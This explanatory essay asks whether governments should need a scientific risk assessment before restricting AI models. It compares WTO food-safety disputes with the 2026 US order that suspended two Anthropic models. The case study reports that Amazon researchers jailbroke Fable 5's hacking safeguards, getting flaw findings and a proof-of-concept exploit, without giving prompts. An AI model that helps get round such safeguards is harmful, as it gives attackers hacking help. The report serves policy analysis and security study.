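# Requiring scientific risk assessment before states restrict AI models

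## The question and the basic ideas

A scientific risk assessment is a documented evaluation of how a harm could happen, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Governments have long used these assessments to regulate food, chemicals and pests, and since 1995 an international treaty has required them to have a scientific basis for health restrictions on traded food, animals and plants. In 2025 and 2026, governments blocked, suspended or delayed several AI models, or products built on them, on grounds ranging from hacking to the handling of personal data. The question is whether states should have to produce a risk assessment before imposing such restrictions.

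That is really three questions, and an answer to one does not settle the others:

1. Must a government document the risk before it restricts a model, or may it act and explain itself later?
2. How strong must the evidence be?
3. Who settles a technical claim when competent experts disagree about it?

Whether a government must write a risk assessment, how strong the evidence in it must be, and who reviews it are separate questions that are easily confused. Someone can want a written assessment behind every restriction and still accept thin evidence in it, because evidence about new models is usually thin. Someone else can set a demanding standard but let the government judge whether it has met it, and the standard may then have little effect. A tribunal of excellent scientists is also of little use if the government never had to write anything down for them to examine.

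### What counts as a restriction

A restriction is a government act that bans, suspends, delays or limits access to an AI model or to a product built on one. A duty to report or disclose is not a restriction. For example, one Florida court circuit requires lawyers to disclose their use of generative AI in certain filings (Scribner, 2026, *How states could effectively ban ChatGPT*), but they may still use it.

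A ban is the bluntest form of restriction. *China switched off millions of AI boyfriends overnight* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Chinese rule of July 2026 that forced the technology companies ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent to pull their AI-companion apps. A suspension takes a model out of use temporarily, as a US government order did in June 2026 with two new models from the developer Anthropic. Later that month, the US administration asked OpenAI to hold back its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI delayed the general release and opened the model only to customers the administration had approved (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*).

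Governments can also leave a model on the market and limit who may use it. On 26 October 2026 Sweden barred government employees from the browser versions of the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude because of concerns about the security of data processing, according to Euronews' *Swedish government blocks ChatGPT and Claude. Here’s why* (2026). Governments can also act through app stores. Italy had the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek removed from the Apple and Google app stores over privacy in January 2025, about a week after its release, according to TechRadar's *Deepseek faces ban in Germany*. The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) acted less directly that June, notifying Apple and Google that the app was illegal content and leaving them to decide whether to block it. Companies also remove apps themselves. Apple pulled the chatbot app Talkie in November 2026 after reports that its characters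 had sent sexual messages to children, according to Sorace's *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store* (2026). An evidence duty on governments would not apply to that decision, because Apple made it about its own store.

"State" covers any government that can restrict AI models, including US states. Illinois already bars AI from providing mental-health treatment independently. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to restrict OpenAI while the state's lawsuit against the company continued. Under his request, OpenAI would have to keep minors off ChatGPT and could not develop new models without safety guardrails that a third party had approved. He argues that OpenAI cannot properly regulate its own technology (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). An attorney general who seeks an injunction has to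 persuade a judge before the restriction begins, whereas a ministry can often issue an order without doing so.

An evidence duty would fit some of these cases poorly. OpenAI's delay followed a request, and a duty that covered only formal orders would miss requests that a company finds hard to refuse. In July 2026 two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which companies got the latest models, while a White House official said that it does not approve private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The ground for the Berlin notice was that DeepSeek unlawfully transferred users' personal data to China, and a regulator can decide whether a transfer breaks the law without estimating anyone's chance of harm. An evidence duty applies most clearly where a government restricts a model because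 of what the model might do or help someone do.

### Hazard, risk and the decision that follows

Risk regulators distinguish between hazard and risk more strictly than most people do. A hazard is anything that can cause harm, while a risk combines the chance that the harm will occur with how bad it would be. A model that can find flaws in software is a hazard because a criminal could use those flaws to break into a hospital's network. The size of the risk depends on who can get at the model, whether its safeguards hold, how fast defenders repair the flaws, and what the criminal could already do with other tools.

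Uncertainty is what assessors do not know about a risk, which is different from the risk being high. They may know quite precisely that a risk is serious, or they may have hardly any idea whether it is serious or trivial. The second situation may well call for a different response.

Risk assessment estimates a risk and describes the uncertainty in that estimate. (Trade law defines the term more narrowly.) Risk management is the political choice of what to do about the result.

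Suppose a hypothetical food preservative causes liver tumours in rats at high doses. The tumours establish the hazard, but to estimate the risk, toxicologists also need to know how much of the preservative people eat and what it does at low doses. In this example, their best estimate at present levels of use is 3 extra cancers per million people over a lifetime, with a plausible range of 0 to 10. In a country of 50 million people, that best estimate means 150 extra cases over a 75-year lifetime, or two a year. The top of the range means 500, or nearly seven a year.

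Four governments could agree on every fact in this assessment, make no scientific mistake, and still regulate the preservative differently. The first accepts up to 10 extra cancers per million from any additive, so it leaves the permitted amount unchanged. The second accepts 1 per million and uses the best estimate. If the risk rises in proportion to the dose, it can meet its target by cutting the permitted amount to a third. The third also accepts 1 per million but wants to meet that target even if the upper figure is right, so it cuts the amount to a tenth. The fourth accepts no added cancer risk from a preservative, so it bans it.

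The assessment still limits how governments can justify a ban. A government that tolerates 10 cases per million cannot cite the assessment as its reason for banning the preservative, and no government can use it to claim that the preservative kills thousands of people a year. A government that bans this preservative at 3 cases per million while allowing a rival product at 40 needs to explain the difference.

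In practice, assessment and management overlap more than the example suggests. Somebody had to choose a method for extrapolating from rats to people and from high doses to low ones, and assessors routinely add safety margins so that their errors fall on the protective side. Choosing which way to err is a value judgement, even when a toxicologist makes it.

### The SPS Agreement

The *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, or SPS Agreement, builds on much the same distinction. "Sanitary" refers to human and animal health, and "phytosanitary" to plant health. Governments concluded the agreement at Marrakesh on 15 April 1994. It took effect on 1 January 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) began overseeing the rules of international trade.

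Its negotiators were worried about health rules whose real purpose was to protect domestic producers. Tariffs had fallen steeply since the 1940s, and governments that still wanted to shield their producers had turned to other means. Victor (2000), in *Risk Management and the World Trading System*, cites an estimate that by 1986 barriers other than tariffs affected nearly 90 percent of US food imports, up from half in 1966. A country that has promised not to raise its tariff on foreign beef can restrict the beef by claiming that it is a health risk, and outsiders will struggle to show that the risk is not real. The WTO Secretariat wrote in a 1998 guide, reprinted in Weiler, Arato and colleagues (2025), *International Trade Law Through the Cases*, that the technical complexity of such a rule makes it a "particularly deceptive" barrier and a difficult one to challenge.

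American farm exporters insisted on new rules for this reason, according to the Farm Foundation (2019), a US agricultural policy organisation. The timing also mattered because governments were negotiating a separate agreement to open up trade in farm goods and, as Prévost (2003) explains in *Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, did not want health regulations to undo it.

The older trade rules, in force since 1948, already allowed exceptions for health and forbade using them as a cover for unjustified discrimination. These rules did not work well. Any member could block the adoption of a ruling, and in 47 years only one panel considered a dispute over food safety or animal and plant health. The ban on discrimination also missed some barriers to imports. A country can forbid a farming method for all farmers, including its own, and still keep out imports if only foreign farmers use it.

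So the negotiators added a test of evidence. Motives are hard to prove, and a government that wants to protect its farmers will rarely write that down, but outsiders can at least examine whether the science supports its health claim. People suspect hidden motives behind AI rules too. Stanciuc reports that some users of the Chinese companion apps think the July rule had to do with the country's birth rate.

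Each government chooses its own level of protection, meaning the amount of risk it will accept, and neither the WTO nor any other international body makes that choice for it. In return, a government may apply a health measure only as far as necessary, must base it on scientific principles, and may not maintain it "without sufficient scientific evidence", except provisionally while evidence is still insufficient. A government that follows an international standard is presumed to have complied, and it may set a stricter rule if a risk assessment supports it. Governments must also publish their rules and, when another government asks, disclose what factors they considered, how they assessed the risk and what level of risk they accepted. In the preservative example, a trading partner could ask where the estimate of 3 cancers per million came from, but could not object that a target of 1 per million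 is too cautious.

Victor found no sign that the Agreement had dragged protection down to a common minimum, as many critics had expected. Countries went on choosing very different levels of protection, and the main effect he saw was on procedure, with governments making more use of risk assessment. This is early evidence, because he was writing in 2000 with only three disputes to go on, but it suggests that requiring governments to show evidence need not force them into the same decision.

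Only a government can bring a WTO complaint against another government. If one country bans another's apples because of a plant disease, for example, the apple growers have to persuade their own government to take up the case. That government must first try to settle the matter in consultations. If the talks fail, a panel of three people hears the case and may take advice from scientific experts. If the panel finds a breach, it will normally recommend that the importing country bring its rule into line with WTO law, which can mean changing a procedure, narrowing the ban or dropping it.

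The rules then allow either side to appeal to a standing Appellate Body, but only on questions of law, so it does not rehear the panel's findings of fact. In December 2019, however, the Appellate Body lost the quorum it needs to hear new appeals, after the United States had blocked appointments.

In the first three years, governments lodged ten complaints that invoked the new obligations and asked for panels on four of them, according to the Secretariat's guide in Weiler and colleagues. The guide attributes this early use of the procedure to the Agreement, which made clear for the first time on what basis a government could challenge such a rule.

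The Agreement does not bind AI policy, because it covers only risks from food and from the pests and diseases of animals and plants. Prévost points out that even a public health measure such as a ban on products containing asbestos falls outside it. Other trade rules might apply to some AI products, but that is a separate legal question. The Agreement is still relevant to the AI debate because it has required governments to show evidence for thirty years, and adjudicators have had to decide how much evidence was enough and what followed when scientists disagreed. It also makes national governments responsible for what their regions do, and one panel applied this rule to a measure by the Australian state of Tasmania.

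The fit with AI is imperfect in at least two ways. The negotiators were concerned about governments protecting domestic firms from foreign competitors, whereas the US order of June 2026 applied to an American company. And because only governments can complain, a developer in Anthropic's position could not have used this kind of procedure against its own government. An evidence duty for AI would have to let developers, or perhaps users, bring the challenge themselves.

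## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use its two newest models. Anthropic had no reliable way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it switched both models off for everyone. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the US government had never before used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

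The order came in a private letter, and much of the rest of the story comes from anonymous sources. The two sides agree on the main dates but disagree about how serious the problem was and what they said to each other before the letter arrived.

### From release to withdrawal

In April 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into complete attacks. The company considered it too dangerous for general release. Anthropic first gave it to 12 US companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, so that they could repair their software before attackers found the flaws (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*). About 40 more US companies followed. Anthropic called this programme Project Glasswing.

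On 9 June Anthropic released two successors, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards to stop it from giving harmful help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Within two days, Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak for Fable 5, a way of getting the model to respond despite its safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, told the company about the jailbreak. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. According to Herrera and Nolan's sources, Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, not only Anthropic's.

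The administration contacted Anthropic the next day, and at 5:21 pm Eastern Time the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the terms quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before giving access to any foreign person, anywhere, until further notice, or face criminal and civil penalties. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal. Both models were offline by 10 pm, while Anthropic's older models stayed available.

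Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. On 26 June Lutnick allowed it to give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). He wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for these partners, but kept the right to change the list at any time. Fable 5 remained under the original order.

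The Commerce Department withdrew all the controls on 30 June. Fable 5, which had been available to the public for three days before it went offline, returned on 1 July after eighteen days.

The withdrawal came with conditions. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. In his letter, quoted by Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". He did not say what change in circumstances would be enough. The law firm Spencer Fane notes in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that the letter also does not promise notice, a hearing or an appeal.

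### The evidence and who had seen it

The central evidence was the Amazon researchers' report. Amazon has said that it does not share details of its security discussions with governments, so the available descriptions come from Anthropic and from an outside expert to whom Anthropic showed the report. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the researchers' prompts led Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit a flaw. The expert, Katie Moussouris of Luta Security, gave a broadly similar description, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. She also signed an open letter against the order, so neither source is neutral.

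Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), posted on the night of the order, says that the government had given the company only verbal evidence of one possible jailbreak. It adds that the company had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order.

Journalists who saw Lutnick's letter described it differently. Bloomberg wrote that he gave no basis for the restrictions. Reuters reported that he warned of an unacceptable risk that the models could reach military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern (iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). Both can be right, because Lutnick named a kind of risk without giving the facts behind it. The government may have held more evidence than it shared. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026),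 four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick on 18 June for the technical evaluations and the factual basis, and offered to hear the answer in a classified meeting.

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report. It says several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. All eight models it names as having attempted the exploit demonstration could produce it, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. These tests are relevant to marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If the results are correct, the outputs in the report gave an attacker almost nothing new.

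They show less about what else someone might have got out of Fable 5 by the same route. That matters because Anthropic itself describes Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model, as better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model. Anthropic had deliberately set its filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin. It says the jailbreak only got through requests of this kind and did not reach the model's dangerous abilities.

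The official who spoke to Axios said that the government also ran tests once it became clear that the issue needed attention, but gave no results or date. It is therefore unclear whether anyone in government had reproduced the jailbreak before Lutnick sent his letter.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, answered questions about the order at a House hearing in July. He testified that the department held no interagency review and did not have to (S&P Global, 2026). He said the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call. When a member pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he said this was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's body for testing AI models. His answer does not establish that CAISI had examined the jailbreak by 12 June. In a statement that appears in Fox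 Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick credited the export control bureau with the evaluation that led him to withdraw the controls.

CAISI's opinion of the safeguards is also known only secondhand. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". The official who spoke to Axios said that CAISI and the National Security Agency had found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and asked for more. Both accounts may be true, since a very strong safeguard can still have a gap that an agency wants closed. By Anthropic's figures, the final version blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests.

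### The government's case

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on X the day after the order. He said a "highly credible trusted partner" of both Anthropic and the government had shown that people could get past Fable 5's safeguards. According to Sacks, the administration asked Amodei to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed the export control when he refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Sacks also said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety.

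Anthropic's own warnings lend this case some support. The company had spent two months saying that Mythos was too dangerous to release, and the safeguards were its basis for making a version public. If outsiders could get round them within days, an official had reason to worry about what others would find. Kahn's *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026) quotes a post by the cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus, who argued that a company that describes its product as a munition in every press release will eventually find a government that believes it. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) criticizes the order's breadth but accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the finding about foreign military intelligence a factual basis.

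Nolan reports that an official also responded to the complaint that other models could do the same. The official said other models on the market did not pose the same national security risk because none exceeded Mythos's level of capability. This argument concerns the model's overall capability, while Anthropic's tests compared particular outputs.

The White House may also have acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026). Anthropic says the White House never raised this suspicion in their talks about the jailbreak and the order. The two sides had already clashed over a foreign telecommunications company on the Mythos access list. The White House says it threatened Anthropic with export controls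 over the company, which it says had ties to the Chinese Communist Party. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that Anthropic cut off the company's access without any such threat (*They screwed us*, 2026).

### Anthropic's case and the open letter

Anthropic argued that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. It said that the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, one that would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities. It had said at launch that no developer could make a model impossible to jailbreak. It argued that if any narrow jailbreak were enough for a recall, developers could hardly release new models.

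The company also disputes the account of its conduct. It says the government explicitly approved Fable 5's release, though none of the officials in these accounts has confirmed this. A source close to the company denies that it refused to resolve the issue. A source familiar with the matter told Herrera and Nolan that, before setting a 90-minute deadline, the government had given no sign that it saw Fable 5 as a national security threat.

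Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair and clear process that is set by statute and "grounded in technical facts".

Some critics suspected the order was retaliation. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic had refused contract terms that would have let the Pentagon use its models for any lawful purpose, because it wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and Anthropic is fighting that label in court. Sacks denied that the dispute had any connection with the export controls. But Rozenshtein notes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to cut the company off.

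Independent support came mainly from the security industry. On 14 June, a group led by Alex Stamos, Facebook's former chief security officer, published an open letter asking Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the restrictions. The letter had more than 40 signatures that evening, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), and more than 100 two days later, according to AP's *Cybersecurity Execs Urge the Trump Administration to Ease Restrictions* (2026). Signatories included executives and researchers from Adobe, Zoom, Sophos and Nvidia.

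The letter said that other leading models had the same issue and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders "without any real risk to justify it". Stamos said the worrying output was a proof of concept, which is code that demonstrates a flaw. Attackers can build on such code, but security teams also need it to understand what they must repair. He said that only the Mythos models could turn a proof of concept into a fully autonomous attack, and that Amazon was not claiming Fable 5 could search something as large as the whole Linux kernel for flaws.

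The signatories know the subject, and many had no obvious stake in Anthropic. But they were speaking partly as users who wanted a defensive tool back, and the number of signatures does not show how many had examined the Amazon report.

The argument that other models are just as capable could also support restricting more of them. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model to carry out a complete ransomware attack on a machine in a demonstration. Jenkins himself took this as a reason to strengthen defences instead of policing models.

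### The legal basis

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which Kessler heads, sends these letters to tell particular companies that they now need a licence for certain exports. The letters take effect immediately, without public comment, and the government does not publish them. The bureau has used them fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*.

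The letter cited two legal grounds. The first was a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second was a regulation that lets the bureau require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Lawyers questioned both the reach of the order and its assumption that letting someone use a model over the internet counts as exporting it. Mayer Brown could find no precedent for using the military-intelligence rule, which names specific countries, to require a licence for every foreign person in the world. A user who sends a model a question gets an answer but never receives the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had taken the position that remote use of cloud software was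 not an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the government's likely reading a considerable stretch. It also suggests that the Commerce Department might defend that reading by arguing that a rival who sends a model enough questions can train a copy on the answers. Rozenshtein, writing before the letter became public, thought there was at least a plausible legal framework for such an order.

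The members of Congress also read the 2018 Act as requiring an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology for control, and asked whether the department had followed these requirements. Kessler argued that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence application, does not need sign-off from other departments. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's authority.

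### The request to delay GPT-5.6

While Anthropic's models were still offline, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure its safeguards were adequate. The request was therefore based on the model's capability, whereas the order against Anthropic had followed a particular safeguard failure.

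OpenAI's own results give some support to the comparison with Mythos. *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the flagship version was competitive with an earlier Mythos model on a test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much output. In tests on two web browsers, however, it found flaws and parts of an attack but did not build a complete, working attack by itself.

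OpenAI began its preview for approved partners on 26 June. It said this kind of government process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and defenders. But it also said cooperating was the fastest way to a wider release. The White House later cleared the model after technical tests, and OpenAI scheduled the general release for 9 July, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.

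### The disputed claims

Some of the disagreements are about facts, and documents, tests or witnesses could in principle settle them:

- whether the jailbreak gave users any dangerous ability that other available models lacked
- whether government testers had reproduced it before 12 June
- what CAISI concluded about the original safeguards
- whether the government had approved Fable 5's release
- whether Amodei refused to fix the problem, or only disputed how serious it was
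- whether a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos
- whether the Pentagon dispute influenced the order, which would be the hardest of these to prove

Others are predictions, for which evidence can only make an answer more or less likely:

- whether foreign military intelligence or criminals would have used Fable 5 to do serious damage
- whether someone would soon have found a much broader jailbreak
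- whether taking the models offline would hurt defenders more than attackers
- whether recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would stop nearly all new releases

The remaining disagreements are political, and people who accepted the same facts and predictions could still differ over them:

- how much risk of misuse the public should accept in return for a widely useful model
- whether the government should act on a credible warning before it has tested the claim
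- how long a developer should have to respond before the government shuts its model down
- how much weight the US government should give to the losses of users abroad

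## What counts as a risk assessment

Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that the order against Anthropic was based on an evaluation of the risks. Almost any government could say the same of almost any restriction, so a duty to provide evidence would mean little without a test of what the evaluation must contain. Trade adjudicators developed such a test in disputes over beef, salmon and apples. In each dispute, the government that had restricted imports lost even though it could produce scientific reports.

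### The treaty's definition

Article 5.1 of the SPS Agreement, which Weiler and colleagues reprint, requires governments to base their health measures on an assessment of the risks, "as appropriate to the circumstances". They must also take account of assessment techniques developed by the relevant international organisations. Annex A, paragraph 4, defines two kinds of assessment.

The government must evaluate how likely a pest or disease is to enter the country, establish itself or spread there, given the protective measures the government might apply. It must also evaluate the biological and economic consequences. For additives, contaminants, toxins and disease-causing organisms in food, it must evaluate only "the potential for adverse effects" on human or animal health.

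Potential means that something could happen, while likelihood means how probable it is. In its ruling on Australian salmon, the WTO's Appellate Body called the differences between the two kinds of assessment substantial, rejecting a suggestion by the European Communities (the EU's name at the WTO until 2009) that potential and likelihood meant much the same. A government worried about the hypothetical preservative could therefore meet the food definition by showing that the amounts people eat can cause tumours, without saying how probable a tumour is. To keep out a beetle, it has to say how probable it is that the beetle will arrive and spread.

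Article 5.2 requires assessors to consider available scientific evidence and practical matters such as production methods, inspection and testing, local ecological conditions and quarantine. Article 5.3 adds economic factors, but only for risks to animals and plants: lost production or sales, the cost of eradicating the pest, and whether another way of limiting the risk would be more cost-effective.

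### Hormones in beef

In the 1970s Europeans became alarmed about hormones in meat. Farmers in France had illegally given veal calves the synthetic hormone DES, and people in Italy suspected that veal was causing hormonal irregularities in adolescents. Consumer groups called for a boycott. The EU restricted hormones in farm animals in 1981 and extended the ban in 1988. The later dispute concerned six hormones used to make cattle grow faster, three natural and three synthetic. The United States allowed all six for this purpose, so the ban shut out beef from American cattle treated with them.

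The EU's own scientific advice did not support a total ban. A working group under Professor G. E. Lamming concluded that the three natural hormones would not harm consumers if farmers used them under appropriate conditions. In 1984 the European Commission proposed allowing controlled use of these three, but the European Parliament and the member states' ministers rejected the proposal. The Pimenta Report of 1989, which came from a parliamentary inquiry, backed the ban. It argued that only a ban would restore consumers' confidence, and that farms could not in practice meet the strict conditions on which the scientists had relied. A scientific conference that the Commission organised in 1995 again found no evidence that using the natural hormones to promote growth endangered consumers.

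The United States and Canada challenged the ban, and a WTO panel ruled against it in 1997. The Appellate Body also ruled against it in early 1998 but rejected much of the panel's reasoning. Its report in *EC – Hormones* still provides the basic rules on what an assessment must contain.

The EU relied heavily on work by the International Agency for Research on Cancer, along with articles and opinions by individual scientists. This evidence showed that hormones can cause cancer, but it concerned the hormones in general and did not evaluate the residues left in meat from cattle given them for growth. The Appellate Body called the studies relevant but not specific enough. Studies of growth promotion mostly found it safe if farmers followed good veterinary practice.

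The gap was widest for the synthetic hormone melengestrol acetate (MGA). The EU reasoned that MGA imitates the natural hormone progesterone, so evidence about progesterone and related hormones should count. The Appellate Body answered that none of this evidence showed how closely MGA resembled those hormones or how eating its residues would affect people. The United States and Canada knew of assessments of MGA but declined to share them because they were proprietary and confidential. The EU still lost on MGA because it had no assessment. AI regulators could easily end up in the same position, since a developer usually knows far more about its new model than anyone else.

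The Appellate Body was more generous to governments on the size of the risk. One expert, Dr Lucier, had estimated that about 110,000 of every million women would get breast cancer, and that one of these cases would come from eating meat from treated animals. The panel had dismissed this as a statistical range of 0 to 1 in a million. The Appellate Body held that the treaty sets no minimum size of risk and does not require a government to quantify it. It added that, if Lucier was right, up to 371 people in the EU could get cancer. (It multiplied by the whole population of 371 million, but Lucier's estimate covered only women, so it implies about half that number.) But Lucier had not based his estimate on studies of residues in treated meat, so it could not outweigh the studies that had examined them.

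However, a government cannot rely on the uncertainty that remains because science can never prove a substance perfectly safe. That uncertainty exists for every substance, so it could be used to justify any ban. The Appellate Body agreed with the panel that this "theoretical uncertainty" is not a risk that an assessment should evaluate.

The part of the ruling on misuse may be the most useful for AI. The EU argued that some farmers would inject the wrong dose or ignore the rules, and that inspectors would not catch them. The panel thought these concerns were not scientific and belonged to risk management. The Appellate Body replied that the treaty never mentions risk management, and that assessors may consider abuse and poor enforcement. It wrote that the risk that matters is the one "in the real world where people live and work and die".

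But the EU had not assessed misuse. It never gave the panel the evidence behind the Pimenta Report. Only one paper from the 1995 conference examined misuse and control systematically, and it offered a theoretical framework without investigating what happened on farms or at borders. The Appellate Body wrote that this was, at best, the beginning of an assessment.

The panel had wanted proof that European officials took the studies into account when they adopted the ban or later, but the Appellate Body found no such requirement in the treaty. It looked for an objective connection between the measure and an assessment, and allowed a government to rely on an assessment by another government or an international organisation. So a government must be able to produce an assessment when someone challenges its measure, but it need not have written or even read one before it acted. A rule that AI regulators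 must assess risks before they restrict models would therefore require more than the SPS Agreement does.

The European Commission welcomed the ruling, noting that the Appellate Body had reversed two of the panel's three conclusions. The dispute went on for years. The United States retaliated over what it regarded as Europe's refusal to comply, and the Appellate Body ruled on that disagreement in 2008.

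### Salmon and apples

The other two disputes concerned diseases of animals and plants, so the governments had to assess likelihood. Australia prohibited imports of fresh, chilled and frozen salmon to keep out fish diseases, and Canada complained. The Appellate Body derived three steps from the definition. An assessment of this kind must:

1. identify the diseases that the government wants to keep out, and the biological and economic damage they could do
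2. evaluate how likely they are to enter, establish themselves or spread, and how likely the damage is
3. evaluate that likelihood again under each of the measures that the government might apply

Australia's long official report from 1996 covered 24 diseases and passed the first step, but it failed the second. A 1995 draft had recommended letting in salmon without heads, gills or guts, under specified conditions. In the final version, Australia gave more weight to unknowns and often stated only that harm was possible. The panel had been willing to assume that "some" evaluation of likelihood was enough, but the Appellate Body was not. Australia could have expressed the likelihood in words instead of numbers, and it could have chosen to accept no risk at all. But it still had to work out how likely the diseases were to arrive, even with gaps in the evidence.

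The report failed the third step because it set out five policies, from heat treatment to gutting the fish, but did not substantially compare how much each would reduce the overall risk. The report covered only ocean-caught Pacific salmon, and Australia had not claimed to have an assessment for other Canadian salmon.

Australia's later import rules suggest that governments can meet the test. Taylor recounts that Australia lifted the ban in July 1999 and issued new rules. Canada challenged those as well, and this time a panel found that all but one of the provisions rested on proper risk analyses.

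*Japan – Apples* concerned fire blight, a bacterial infection of apple and pear trees. Japan would take American apples only from orchards that passed regular tests and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Japan Taken to Task on Apple Restrictions*, had a 500-metre buffer zone around them. The legal commentary *Japan – Measures Affecting the Importation of Apples* explains that infected fruit oozes bacteria, which wind, rain, insects or birds carry to open flowers, where the bacteria multiply and enter the plant. An imported apple could therefore start an outbreak only if it was infected, ended up near a suitable plant in flower, and passed the bacteria on.

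Japan's 1999 assessment did not follow this route closely. According to the WTO appeal report, the panel found that Japan had studied several plants that can carry fire blight and drawn a general conclusion about all of them, which mixed up the risk from apples with the risk from other carriers, some of them more likely to bring in the disease. The panel also found that Japan had skipped steps in estimating the probability of entry and had not considered measures other than those already in place. There was plenty of evidence on apples themselves, and it indicated that the risk from mature apples without symptoms was negligible. Japan appealed, and the Appellate Body rejected all six of its legal claims, according to Just Food's *Japan loses US apples row at WTO*.

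### Mexico's corn restrictions

A more recent dispute arose under the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada (USMCA), which has its own chapter on food, animal and plant health. In February 2023 Mexico issued a decree banning genetically engineered corn for human consumption and phasing out its use in animal feed. The United States took the dispute to a panel that August. The panel found for the United States on all seven claims on 20 December 2024, according to the US Trade Representative's *United States Welcomes Mexico’s Actions Towards Resolving USMCA Biotech Corn Dispute*.

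Mexico defended its policy partly as a way to honour commitments to Indigenous rights and biodiversity, but the panel treated every challenged part of the decree as a health measure that needed a risk assessment. The Institute for Agriculture and Trade Policy (IATP, 2025) objects that the panel accepted the American version of most disputed facts and relied on questionable science. If that is right, requiring evidence can favour the side whose scientists the adjudicators find more persuasive.

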